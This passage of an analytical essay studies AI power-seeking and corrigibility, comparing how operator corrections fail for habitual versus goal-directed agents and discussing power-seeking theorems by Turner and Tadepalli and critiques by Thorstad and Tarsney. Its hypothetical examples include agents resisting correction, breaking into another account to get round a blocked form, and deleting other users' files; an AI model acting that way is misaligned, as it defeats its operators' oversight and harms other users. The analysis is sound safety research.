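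The researchers mention this but did not test it. Their results give some reason to think that an agent can resist drift and still accept correction. GPT-5.1 resisted drift most consistently, and it also adopted the new goal when the researchers changed its instructions. An agent can keep to its current instructions without holding on to the same goal after those instructions change.

A change of goal in an imaginary investment fund is an easy test of corrigibility, though, because the model had no evident stake in either goal. An agent that wanted computing time for itself might respond differently if it learned that its operators were about to take that time away.

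### Which correction is available

The invented figures below show the chance that each correction fails to stop an agent from gathering computing time.

| Agent | Removing the purpose fails | Blocking the usual action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible, wants computing time as a means | 0 | 0.8 |
| Habitual | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wants computing time for itself | 1 | 0.8 |

If operators can only remove the purpose, the flexible agent is the easiest to stop, and the habitual agent is as hard to stop as the one that wants computing time as an end in itself. If they can only block the usual action, the habitual agent is by far the easiest to stop. The agent that wants computing time as an end in itself is never easier to stop than either of the others.

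Operators may not know in advance which correction they will be able to make. Let p be the chance that they can only remove the purpose, and 1 − p the chance that they can only block the action. The chances of failing to stop the flexible and habitual agents are:

- flexible agent: 0.8 × (1 − p)
- habitual agent: p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

Operators fail to stop the flexible and habitual agents equally often when p is about 0.41. If p is 0.2, they fail to stop the flexible agent 64% of the time and the habitual agent 28% of the time. If p is 0.6, they fail 32% of the time with the flexible agent and 64% with the habitual agent, so the habitual agent is harder to stop.

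The value of p depends on the resource and the company. A company can cancel one job, but it can't easily make computing time useless for all future work, and a flexible agent may want to save some up. Blocking a form is difficult if other agents need it for legitimate requests or if closing it would interrupt important work.

When operators can both remove the purpose and try blocking, an agent continues only if both corrections fail. If removing the purpose does not change the chance that blocking fails, the chance that the agent continues is 0 for the flexible agent, 0.1 for the habitual agent and 0.8 for the agent that wants computing time for its own sake. Rigidity is then a fairly small problem when it affects only the agent's means, but still a large one when it affects the agent's end.

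The table also leaves out how much damage each agent does when a correction fails. Suppose the habitual agent wastes €10 of computing time, while the flexible agent gets around the closed form by breaking into another account, which costs €1,000. With p at 0.6, correction fails with probability 0.64 for the habitual agent and 0.32 for the flexible one, so their expected losses are 0.64 × €10 = €6.40 and 0.32 × €1,000 = €320. The flexible agent's expected loss is 50 times as large, even though it is easier to stop.

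This would change if the routine itself were destructive. If the habitual agent frees up memory by deleting other users' files, and the deletion also costs €1,000, its expected loss rises to €640. The chances of 0 and 1 are also simplifications, because a flexible agent might not believe that the company has cancelled the job, and a weak habit might give way to a clear instruction.

### Retargetable training and fixed policies

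Some of the concern about AI power-seeking comes from mathematical results about what agents tend to choose. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call a decision-making method *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They illustrate this with a version of the video game Pac-Man in which either a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple.

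Suppose the settings give the three endings values of 10, 5 and 0, and Pac-Man chooses the ending with the highest value. There are six ways to assign these values. Death is worth 10 in two of them, and a fruit is worth 10 in the other four, so twice as many settings lead Pac-Man to survive as to die. Turner and Tadepalli count survival as seeking power because it keeps more options open.

Their theorem generalises this count. Suppose that for every setting that leads to one set of outcomes, we can rearrange the values to produce n settings that lead to another set, without counting any of them twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The agent doesn't have to make the best possible choice, and the theorem also covers some agents that choose at random or learn by trial and error.

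The theorem adds little to our understanding of a policy that never changes, because we already know what the policy will do. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a "stubborn" rule that chooses death whatever the values are, which is not retargetable. A rule that always chose a fruit would meet their formal definition of retargetability, but only trivially, because it would never choose death and so there would be no settings to redirect.

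A rigid agent can therefore still seek power, even though nobody can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. A company might train agents for a thousand jobs by changing what it rewards. If computing time helps with most of those jobs, most of the agents may learn to gather it. One of them could keep gathering it out of habit after training ends, when a change of job no longer affects what it does.

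The theorem does not show that any particular agent will seek power, or that an agent will continue once power is useless to it. It also counts every rearrangement of the values equally, whereas developers choose rewards with particular aims in mind. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability seems less worrying if it extends only to an agent's actions and not to the final outcomes. An example would be a training method that could teach an agent different opening moves but not different long-term results.

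The quality of the training method also matters. In the Atari adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN cannot learn to leave the first room, however the rewards are changed. A method that can explore three more rooms will find a sword in them. If an agent trained with that method stays in the first room because a key is worth more than the sword, swapping their values will make it leave to get the sword.

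Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable. If they are right, better methods could produce more agents that gather power, but we could not tell from the theorem whether those agents do so by habit or by planning.

### From useful power to dangerous power

Thorstad argues that results of this kind fall well short of showing that AI agents would disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims:

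- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI agent might similarly find power useful and still decline to take it at other people's expense.

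An agent's other values are more likely to restrain it from seeking power if it thinks before it acts. An agent that values privacy might decide not to collect passwords if it considered the matter, but a habit could lead it to collect them without thinking. Rigidity could therefore weaken this restraint.

Thorstad's main criticism of the theorems is that they predict behaviour by counting possible values. He directs it at the 2021 theorem by Turner and others that Turner and Tadepalli extended, and expects much of it to apply to later theorems. In his example, he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to rearrange his values that favour crime, but doesn't make him any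 more likely to commit one.

He makes a similar point with an imaginary network of harmless states called Dreamland, where an agent might spend its time counting sheep. The 2021 theorem implies that agents tend to avoid being shut down because a shut-down agent has only one state available to it. If developers replaced that state with a large enough Dreamland with no way out, the same reasoning would imply that agents tend to go there, so developers could make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its choices.

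These objections weaken the case for learned routines less. In the data-processing example, we expect agents to request computing time because the requests helped them during training, and we don't need to count all the goals they might have had. But the same reasoning gives little support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A habit of filling in one form would hardly let an agent overcome determined human opposition, because the agent would need to find new means, as one with a rigid end might.

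Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about more capable systems from examples such as the key-collecting agent. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it said no, because the game gives points only for opening chests. This shows that the model could recognize the mistake, but not that it would avoid it in play. In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a useless key even though it had enough information to recognize that the key was useless. A devaluation test is useful because it measures what an agent does with such information.

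Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the older view against Dmitri Gallow and the objections Thorstad raised in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but that the claim may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. For example, a second machine might help with one job, while access to a database helps with another. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

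Tarsney assumes that an agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its goals best. A habitual agent does not fit that assumption, since it may request a machine that serves none of its goals. To predict what it will do, its operators would need to know which requests its training strengthened and what prompts them.
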